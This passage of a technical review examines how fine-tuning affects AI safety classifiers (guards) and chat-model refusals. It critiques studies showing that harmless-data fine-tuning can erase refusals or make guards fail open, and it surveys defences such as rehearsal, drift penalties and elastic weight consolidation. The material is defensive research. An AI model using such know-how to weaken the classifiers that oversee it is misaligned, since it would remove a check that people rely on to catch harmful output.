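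The geometry of low-rank fine-tuning gives only modest reason to expect a classifier to keep its old abilities. On a matrix with 1,024 input dimensions, a rank-16 correction responds to at most 16 directions in the input. An old ability is safe from that correction if the inputs that use it lie mostly in the other directions. But training tends to produce directions that help separate unsafe text from safe text, and old harm categories are likely to share them. Even a rank-1 correction can have a large effect, because it can add nearly the same vector to every input's representation, which is enough to shift every verdict.

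The learning rate may matter more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. At the rates Alderete and colleagues first chose from earlier research, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 points on the Aegis test in every pairing trained without reasons. When they searched for the best rate for each method on the encoder, both did best at a quarter of the original rate, and LoRA improved much more. In a new comparison with 15 seeds each, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, equivalent under the 2-point margin they had fixed in advance. They did not search for better rates on the decoder.

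LoRA showed no general advantage on outside data. At the original learning rates, it did worse than full fine-tuning on WildJailbreak and OR-Bench in three of the four pairings. This is only weak evidence against LoRA, because scores on OR-Bench varied by as much as 13 to 18 points between seeds for some models, and LoRA's learning rate was too high for at least the encoder. Still, the results do not support the idea that LoRA protects a guard's broader abilities.

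The amount of training also varies widely among models fine-tuned with LoRA. Ghosh and colleagues trained the Aegis guards at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, half the rate Meta used for Llama Guard. Alderete and colleagues started at 2 × 10⁻⁴, and Elesedy and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁴ for 30 epochs in their revised version. The low Aegis rate may help explain why Llama Guard's ranking of inputs changed so little in the Aegis derivatives. A derivative trained with LoRA at 300 times that rate could end up much further from its base.

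None of these studies ran a fair test, which would start both methods from the same guard, tune each one's learning rate, and compare recall on the old categories once both have learned the new policy equally well.

### What LoRA-Guard's results say about new domains

*LoRA-Guard* attaches a LoRA adapter and a classification head to a chat model, so that one set of weights can both write answers and moderate them. Switching the adapter off restores the original chat model exactly, so the paper's claim to avoid forgetting applies only to chat. The chat model was never trained as a guard, so the design includes nothing to preserve an earlier ability to moderate.

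In the first version of the paper, Elesedy and colleagues tested how well each classifier handled data it hadn't trained on. They trained on either ToxicChat or OpenAI's moderation set and tested on both. The table gives the median AUPRC over three seeds.

| Chat model | ToxicChat to ToxicChat | ToxicChat to OpenAI | OpenAI to OpenAI | OpenAI to ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
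| Llama 2 7B | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.39 |

Training on ToxicChat transferred well to OpenAI's set, with a loss of at most 0.04. Training on OpenAI's set transferred very badly to ToxicChat, and the three Llama 3 runs differed by 0.30. Elesedy and colleagues suggest that ToxicChat may contain most of the harms in OpenAI's set but not the reverse, and that its jailbreak prompts and different input format may make transfer harder. OpenAI's set is also much smaller, with 1,680 prompts. Given this asymmetry, a developer can infer little about performance on the next dataset from one good result on outside data.

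In the revised version, Elesedy and colleagues trained on BeaverTails instead. The adapter on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUPRC of 0.95 on BeaverTails, 0.86 on OpenAI's set and 0.36 on ToxicChat. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 0.89, 0.94 and 0.32 on the same three datasets. On BeaverTails, the adapter scored far lower in some categories than it did overall, with an AUPRC of 0.32 for terrorism and 0.24 for misinformation. Its score for self-harm was 0.70, but the three runs differed by 0.18.

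The paper reports that this adapter wrongly flagged 51% of safe items on OpenAI's set, and attributes the high rate to BeaverTails' low bar for calling something unsafe. But the 51% doesn't fit the paper's other results. The figures for Llama Guard 3 imply that about 61% of the test items were unsafe. If so, the adapter's precision of 0.83 and recall of 0.56 correspond to a false-positive rate of about 18%, close to Llama Guard 3's 17%. The adapter's recall had been 0.88 on BeaverTails, so the clearer problem on OpenAI's set is that it missed a larger share of unsafe items.

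### Mixing old and new data in ExpGuard

ExpGuard gives the best evidence that one guard can learn a specialist policy and still do well on general content. Of its 56,653 training examples, 19,907 come from finance, medicine and law. The other 36,746 are general and come from real chatbot conversations and safety datasets written by people. ExpGuard's developers retrained the guard with each source removed in turn. The table gives F1 in per cent, with the public columns averaged over several benchmarks.

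| Training data | Public prompts | Specialist prompts | Public responses | Specialist responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sources | 85.7 | 93.3 | 78.5 | 92.7 |
| Without specialist data | 85.1 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 92.0 |
| Without real conversations | 84.1 | 93.2 | 77.9 | 92.3 |
| Without human-written data | 81.3 | 93.4 | 73.9 | 92.3 |

Adding the specialist data raised F1 on specialist prompts by 8 points without lowering the public averages. Removing the human-written data lowered both public averages by more than 4 points but left the specialist score level, so a team that tested only on specialist prompts would have missed the decline.

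ExpGuard started from a general language model, so its lower public scores reflect things it never learned, and the experiment can't measure forgetting. The public benchmarks also partly resemble the training data, since about three-quarters of the human-written data comes from Aegis 2.0, whose test set is one of the benchmarks. The averages don't separate harm categories, some of which have few examples. The whole collection, including the test set, has only 158 examples on illegal weapons.

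Still, the results suggest that training on examples of the old policy alongside the new ones is a practical way to keep old coverage. BabelGuard's developers did this with about five examples per old rule. Meta never released Llama Guard's original training data, so most people who build on the model have to collect or write their own examples for each of its categories, including rare ones such as self-harm and weapons.

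## Forgetting after fine-tuning on harmless data

A model forgets when new training weakens an ability it learned earlier. A safety classifier could lose recall on an old harm category, stop applying its written policy, or stop returning verdicts.

A short run of training on harmless text can wipe out a guard's safety behaviour, according to a single 2026 study. This is the strongest published claim about forgetting in guards. The study's method comes from earlier work on chat models.

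### Chat models that stop refusing

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After one epoch of training, the share of answers rated 5 rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the answers more harmful. Both models were more vulnerable to instructions about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than to other categories, on every harmless dataset tested.

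Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes: the models forgot their safety training, or helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. Fine-tuning on Alpaca trains a chat model to do what the user asks, which is the opposite of refusing. This conflict doesn't carry over directly to guards, because guards write labels and Alpaca has no labels.

A later paper, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found a faster loss of refusals in chat models that had refused almost every harmful request. After training on 100 harmless examples, the models complied with up to 85.7% of such requests, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The researchers then measured the signals for refusing and complying at each layer. After training, the refusal signal still grew through the layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher. Training had overridden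 these models' ability to refuse without erasing it, since a fixed opening in the style of a refusal cut the attack success rate by 50% without any more training, and a few safety examples restored refusals.

It is less clear which harmless examples cause the damage. Fraser and colleagues describe earlier work in which lists, bullet points and mathematical formats caused the most damage. Guo and colleagues found that random examples caused about as much damage as examples chosen because they conflicted with the model's safety training.

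### Three guards trained on Alpaca

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Granite Guardian 3.0 2B, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard on 2,000 random Alpaca examples. They stored each guard's weights in four bits and trained a rank-8 LoRA correction to the attention and feed-forward matrices. Training ran for three epochs with 32 examples per update, or about 188 updates. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the rate Alderete and colleagues first used for LoRA, so the training was fairly light.

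Alpaca teaches a guard to answer the user instead of classifying the message, so the experiment tests what happens when someone trains a guard as if it were a chat model. The study presents Alpaca as a stand-in for the data a developer might use to adapt a guard to medicine or law, but developers of derived guards train on text labelled safe or unsafe.

Fine-tuning on labelled data has milder effects. The Aegis derivatives, for example, matched or beat Llama Guard on most outside benchmarks. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) built a small guard from GPT-2 and updated it on successive waves of new jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. After the last update, its median F1 on the original kind of data was 85%, having varied by only 0.4 points either way during the updates. Llama Guard 8B, the paper's best baseline, ended at 80%. The stable F1 is good evidence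 against a general collapse, but the guard could still have lost a small harm category without much change in F1.

### Measuring the geometry inside a guard

Hossain and colleagues also looked for damage in the guards' hidden states, the vectors that a model computes for each token at each layer. They used the vector *h*(*x*) at the last token of each prompt *x*. Their probe set had 38 distinct harmful prompts and 20 distinct harmless ones, some repeated to make 40 of each.

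The researchers first defined a "safety subspace", a small set of directions meant to capture the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. They subtracted each class's average vector from the vectors in that class and stacked the results as rows of a matrix, along with 32 copies of the difference between the two averages, multiplied by five. They then used a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the rows vary most, and kept the top 32 as *U*.

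Drift is the average distance that training moves a prompt's vector within this subspace, and the drift ratio compares it with the total movement:

drift = average of ‖*U*(*h*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*x*) − *h*ₒₗ𝒹(*x*))‖

drift ratio = drift / average of ‖*h*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*x*) − *h*ₒₗ𝒹(*x*)‖

The Fisher score measures how far apart the two classes are, relative to how spread out each one is. With μ for a class's average vector and σ for its average spread:

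Fisher score = ‖μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)‖ / (σ(harmful) + σ(harmless))

CKA, or centred kernel alignment, compares the overall arrangement of prompts before and after training. For each version of the guard, a table *K* records how similar every pair of prompts is. A statistic called HSIC measures how well two such tables agree:

CKA = HSIC(*K*ₙₑᵥᵥ, *K*ₒₗ𝒹) / √(HSIC(*K*ₙₑᵥᵥ, *K*ₙₑᵥᵥ) × HSIC(*K*ₒₗ𝒹, *K*ₒₗ𝒹))

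A CKA of 1 means that the prompts keep the same pattern of similarities, and 0 means that the two patterns are unrelated. A high CKA doesn't guarantee that a guard still works. Rotating all the vectors together leaves CKA unchanged but can change the verdict, because the guard's last layer uses particular directions in the vector space.

The table gives the final-layer results. "Penalty" refers to the study's remedy. The three behaviour columns show percentages of 20 harmful prompts.

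| Guard and version | Refusal | Compliance | Ambiguous | Fisher score | CKA | Distance between class averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, original | 85 | 0 | 15 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 12.19 |
| Granite Guardian, fine-tuned | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Granite Guardian, with penalty | 75 | 5 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 11.36 |
| Llama Guard 3, original | 5 | 5 | 90 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 12.34 |
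| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned | 15 | 10 | 75 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 9.97 |
| Llama Guard 3, with penalty | 25 | 10 | 65 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 11.25 |
| WildGuard, original | 35 | 0 | 65 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 11.03 |
| WildGuard, fine-tuned | 5 | 5 | 90 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 7.94 |
| WildGuard, with penalty | 20 | 0 | 80 | 1.08 | 0.86 | 8.64 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that CKA and the Fisher score predict a guard's behaviour more reliably than drift does, but their own results support this poorly. After fine-tuning, WildGuard's Fisher score rose while its refusal rate fell, and Llama Guard 3's score fell while its refusal rate rose. Both guards had a CKA of 0.83 even though their refusal rates moved in opposite directions. Only Granite Guardian's results fit the claim well.

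The paper also gives conflicting distances. In its plot of Granite Guardian's final layer, the class averages are 20.39 apart in the original model, 0.04 after fine-tuning and 2.80 with the remedy. The remedy therefore restored only 14% of the original distance by the plot's figures, but 93% by the table's. For WildGuard, the text reports that the remedy raised the distance from 37.1 to 62.7, while the table shows a fall from 11.03 to 8.64. Until someone explains these differences, the geometric results are weak evidence.

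### What the refusal rates measure

The researchers scored behaviour by searching each output for keywords. They counted an output as a refusal if it explicitly declined, as compliance if it gave harmful content, and otherwise as ambiguous. This works tolerably for chat models, but a guard's correct output for a harmful prompt is a label, which is neither a refusal nor an answer.

Before any fine-tuning, Llama Guard 3 was "ambiguous" on 90% of the 20 prompts and "refused" only one. These figures give almost no information about how many of the prompts it would have labelled unsafe. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, its refusal rate rose from 5% to 15%. That is a difference of two prompts, and it can't mean that Alpaca made the guard safer.

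Granite Guardian's fall from 17 refusals to none is too large to be chance. If all 17 changes went the same way, the exact test gives a probability of about 1 in 65,000. Its output clearly changed, but the paper doesn't list the keywords used to identify refusals, so it is hard to know what counted as a refusal from a guard that IBM trained to answer "Yes" or "No".

WildGuard's fall from seven refusals to one is of borderline statistical significance. If the remaining refusal was one of the original seven, there were six losses and no gains, and the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is 3.1%. If it was a new one, there were seven losses and one gain, and the probability is 7.0%.

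The study doesn't report recall or a false-positive rate for any of the guards, so it doesn't measure coverage.

### WildGuard's attack success by harm category

For WildGuard, the study also reports attack success on four sets of harmful prompts, as judged by Llama Guard 3. The overall rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning. The percentages for the four sets are consistent with a total of 392 prompts, with 36 successes before fine-tuning and 67 after. A rise this large is unlikely to be chance, because McNemar's statistic must be at least 31² / 103, or 9.3, whichever prompts changed, and the usual cut-off is 3.84.

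The rise doesn't show that WildGuard missed more harmful prompts, because the judge apparently counted an attack as successful when WildGuard wrote something harmful, as it would for a chat model. Training on Alpaca probably made WildGuard answer more prompts instead of labelling them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 3 is an unreliable judge of meaningless answers.

Hossain and colleagues write that attack success rose in 14 of 22 harm categories, but their table shows a rise in 11, no change in nine and a fall in two. The version below converts the table's percentages into numbers of prompts, which is possible because each category's percentages fit a total of either 10 or 16 prompts.

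| Category | Prompts | Original | Fine-tuned | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware and hacking | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Illegal goods and services | 16 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Hate, harassment and discrimination | 16 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Illegal | 16 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Violence | 16 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Sexual or adult content | 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Sexual content | 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Privacy | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chemical and biological | 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
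| Misinformation and disinformation | 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expert advice | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud and deception | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine others combined | 114 | 8 | 8 | 3 |

No category rose by more than three prompts, and the exact test needs a net change of at least six to show a significant difference. The 30-point rise for malware, the largest in the table, comes from three prompts out of ten. The paper suggests that WildGuard's original training covers chemical and biological harm especially well, because the attack success rate in that category started at 0% and barely rose. But with 16 prompts, a true rate of 17% could also produce 0%. The table supports a general rise, but each category has too few prompts to show which ones are fragile.

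### The specialisation hypothesis

Hossain and colleagues propose a "specialization hypothesis" to explain why Granite Guardian did so badly. They suggest that guards encode the difference between harmful and harmless text in a few directions, which makes them efficient but also brittle, because fine-tuning disturbs exactly those directions. The hypothesis explains the results only if guards concentrate safety information in this way, Granite Guardian does so more than the other two guards, ordinary training disturbs these directions more than other directions, and guards lose more than chat models as a result.

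The study doesn't measure concentration in the original guards. It keeps 32 directions for each, so the size of the subspace can't show whether a guard relies on a few directions or many. Guo and colleagues measured a kind of concentration in the general model they started from, based on how strongly changes to the weights affect the right answer. The leading directions accounted for 49% of this sensitivity for safety and 27% for science questions. Since safety seems concentrated in general models too, concentration alone can't distinguish guards from them.

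The claim that Granite Guardian is the most concentrated is inferred from how much training damaged it. Its drift ratio after training was 0.77, compared with 0.65 for WildGuard and 0.51 for Llama Guard 3. It is circular to infer concentration from the damage and then use concentration to explain the damage. An independent measure would have to come from the original guards, such as how much of the gap between the two classes remains after removing the top one, two or five directions.

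The evidence that training disturbs safety directions in particular is somewhat better. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a change in a random direction would give a drift ratio of about √(32/4096), or 0.09. The observed ratios are far higher. But the method adds only one direction for the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The others mainly capture differences within each class, such as topic or wording. Any large disruption would probably show up in these directions, whether or not it had much to do with safety. Repeating the measurement with two groups of harmless prompts, such as cooking and history, would show how high the ratio gets without any safety content.

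The paper's comparison with chat models doesn't hold up. The paper compares Granite Guardian's 85-point fall with drops of about 55 points that it attributes to Qi and colleagues. In Qi and colleagues' Alpaca experiments, the share of answers rated most harmful rose by 15.8 points for Llama 2 and 26.3 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and those figures come from a different measure. Guo and colleagues found an equally severe collapse in chat models after far fewer examples. One of the three guards also "refused" more often after training.

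A numerical fault in the four-bit model may be a simpler explanation for Granite Guardian's results. Its Fisher score, CKA and distance were all zero, as they would be if the model produced the same vector for every prompt. It would be surprising if 188 small updates caused that. The study reports one run per guard, and repeating the Granite Guardian run with other seeds and 16-bit weights would test this explanation with little compute.

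### When a guard returns no valid verdict

The study does support a narrower warning that fine-tuning on data with no verdicts can change a guard's output so much that an application can no longer use it. The consequences depend on how the application handles unexpected output, which developers may not think much about. An application that blocks a message only when the guard outputs "unsafe" will let the message through on any other output, while one that passes a message only when the guard outputs "safe" will block it.

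Suppose a guard's valid verdicts catch 90% of unsafe messages and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones. The table shows what happens when 10% or all of its outputs are invalid, assuming invalid outputs are equally common for safe and unsafe messages.

| Rule for an invalid output | 10% invalid: unsafe stopped | 10% invalid: safe stopped | All invalid: unsafe stopped | All invalid: safe stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
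| Let the message through | 81% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Block the message | 91% | 11.8% | 100% | 100% |

A classifier that blocks everything is disruptive, but users will complain and someone will fix it. Letting everything through is more dangerous because the service appears to work normally. Hossain and colleagues similarly note that in systems of several AI agents, incoherent guard output can pass unnoticed into the next step.

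Forcing the guard to output one of its two verdict words only hides the failure, because the verdict may be close to random. A safer application accepts only exact verdicts, counts all other outputs as errors, and sends the messages that caused them to the base guard or a human reviewer. A sudden rise in errors after an update is a good reason to go back to the earlier weights.

Guo and colleagues' results suggest that some guards that seem to have stopped working may be easy to repair. If a guard still separates harmful from harmless text internally but no longer outputs verdicts, a small amount of labelled data might restore them. A developer could check for this separation by training a simple classifier on the hidden states of a middle layer. If the classifier works on new prompts, the guard has kept the information it needs.

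### A penalty on drift

The remedy in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* adds a second term to the training loss. During fine-tuning, it compares the hidden states of the guard and a frozen copy of the original on the probe prompts, and penalizes movement within the safety subspace:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × penalty

penalty = average over *x* of Σ ‖*F* ⊙ *U*(*h*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*x*) − *h*ₒₗ𝒹(*x*))‖²

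The sum runs over the chosen layers. *F* gives each direction its own weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Hossain and colleagues call these weights Fisher information, which normally means the average squared gradient of a model's log-probability, a measure of how sensitive its output is. Their formula instead averages the squared activation along each direction, so it protects directions with large activations, which may not be the ones the verdict depends on.

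The method is designed to adapt the strength λ during training. Every 20 steps, it computes the cosine *s* between the gradients of the two losses, which is 1 when the gradients agree and −1 when they conflict. After smoothing, it multiplies λ by 1 − 0.025*s*. A run of 188 updates includes only about nine of these adjustments, so λ can move from its starting value of 0.1 only to between 0.08 and 0.125, and the adaptation can hardly have affected the results.

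With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts instead of none. WildGuard's attack success fell to 3.6% (14 of 392 prompts), below the original guard's 9.2%. Again, fewer unsafe outputs don't prove better detection. In the physical harm category, one of ten prompts succeeded with the penalty and none without it. The paper attributes this to thin coverage of physical harm in the probe set, but a difference of one prompt could be chance.

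These results are promising, because keeping a guard close to its original behaviour on a set of safety prompts is a reasonable goal. But the study doesn't report how well the guards learned Alpaca, so the penalty may have preserved the old behaviour partly by preventing new learning. It also doesn't compare the penalty with simpler options, such as a lower learning rate or adding the 38 harmful prompts to the training data with correct labels. The geometric measures use the same probe prompts as the penalty, so they can't show whether the protection extends to other prompts.

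### Rehearsal of old data

Researchers have tested rehearsal (replaying old examples during new training) most on chat models, where the old task is refusing harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers rated most harmful fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Using 1,000 examples didn't lower it further (22.1%). The original model's share was 5.5%, so rehearsal reversed less than half of the increase.

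In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) safety-trained Llama 2 7B themselves, so they knew exactly what that training contained. Training the model on Alpaca then raised its share of harmful answers from 3.33% to 32.33%. Mixing in safety examples equal to 3% of the data lowered the share to 21.67%, and a variant that pairs the safety examples with a trigger phrase lowered it to 3.67%.

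The choice of safety examples also matters. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus between 50 and 1,000 safety examples, and scored its answers from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). The average score was 2.37 without safety examples, 1.48 with 150 random ones, and 1.19 with 150 refusals spread evenly over harm categories. By 1,000 examples, the selected sets had almost no advantage over random ones (0.53 against 0.57). Too many safety examples also made the model refuse harmless questions. The paper doesn't say whether its Llama 2 model had safety training to begin with, so the lower scores may reflect new learning as much as retention.

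BabelGuard and ExpGuard provide the closest evidence for guards, but neither has a before-and-after test. Spreading the examples evenly over categories seems even more important for a guard than for a chat model, since a random sample from a dataset like Meta's would include very few self-harm prompts.

A developer who can't get the base guard's training data can still use the base guard itself. For any prompt *x*, its score *p*₀(*x*) is a record of its old behaviour, and training can penalize the derivative's score *p*(*x*) for moving away from it:

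penalty = *p*₀ ln(*p*₀ / *p*) + (1 − *p*₀) ln[(1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*)]

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the verdict distributions of the base guard and the fine-tuned guard. The developer would apply it only to prompts from categories that the new policy should treat the same way. It also preserves the base guard's mistakes, so human labels are better where they exist. This kind of penalty is an old idea in research on forgetting, but it needs testing on guards, with recall measured for each category before and after fine-tuning.

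### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, protects individual weights instead of hidden states or verdicts. Before the new training, the developer estimates how much each weight matters to the old task. The new loss then charges more for moving the important ones:

total loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

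Here θᵢ* is the weight's original value, θᵢ its current value and *F*ᵢ its Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability on old examples. If a weight barely affects self-harm verdicts, training can move it freely. If the old examples include no self-harm prompts, the penalty won't protect weights that matter only for such prompts.

Developers can use this method with LoRA, although Hossain and colleagues dismiss the two as incompatible because LoRA freezes the original weights. A LoRA correction still changes the effective weight matrix, and a developer can penalize the entries of that change in the same way, though storing an importance value for every original weight takes a lot of memory. Hossain and colleagues didn't test the method on their guards, and Qi and colleagues mention it as a possible defence for chat models without trying it.

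### On-policy training

In on-policy training, a model learns from answers it has just generated, as the image guards did in their reinforcement learning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared this with ordinary fine-tuning in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 chat models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then measured how far scores fell on the other tasks and on two safety datasets. Models trained with on-policy reinforcement learning had similar or higher scores on the new task, and their other scores fell much less.

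The advantage came mainly from training on the model's own recent answers. Removing the explicit penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases. Ordinary fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each epoch. Answers generated only once, by the original model, weren't enough.

This may not carry over well to a guard that answers with one word. A chat model can usually find a correct answer close to what it would have written anyway. A guard has only two answers, so if the new policy reverses a verdict, the guard has to learn the answer to which it gives low probability. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the correct word. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the gap between the two verdict words in proportion to 1 − *p*, while the simplest form of reinforcement learning pushes it in proportion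 to *p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.05 for a reversed verdict, these values are 0.95 and 0.0475, so the push from reinforcement learning is 20 times weaker.

This fits the image-guard results, where guards trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their performance on other policies but learned the new policy less well. Guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict may benefit more from reinforcement learning, because they can reach the right answer in many ways, but Chen and colleagues tested only chat models.

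### Preparing the base guard, or leaving it alone

All these methods rely on the person who makes the derivative. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) instead prepare the base model for later training. Their method maximizes the lowest average reward among all models within a set KL divergence of the current one, which stand in for the models that later fine-tuning might produce. In practice, this puts extra weight on the model's worst answers. The resulting chat models kept more of their safety behaviour after ordinary fine-tuning. A guard developer such as Meta or IBM could try the same approach before release, which would also protect derivatives whose makers take no precautions, but the published tests cover only chat models.

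*RefusalGuard* (2026) is also a method for chat models, not safety classifiers. It tries to preserve the models' internal geometry during fine-tuning. With this method, attack success stayed near zero even after training on harmful data, while plain LoRA raised it above 70% on several models.

A developer can also avoid forgetting by not retraining the guard. *LiSA* (2026) describes a system that keeps the base guard fixed and turns occasional user reports into reusable guidance. This suits services with too few reported failures to build a training set, but it depends on the guard applying the guidance correctly.
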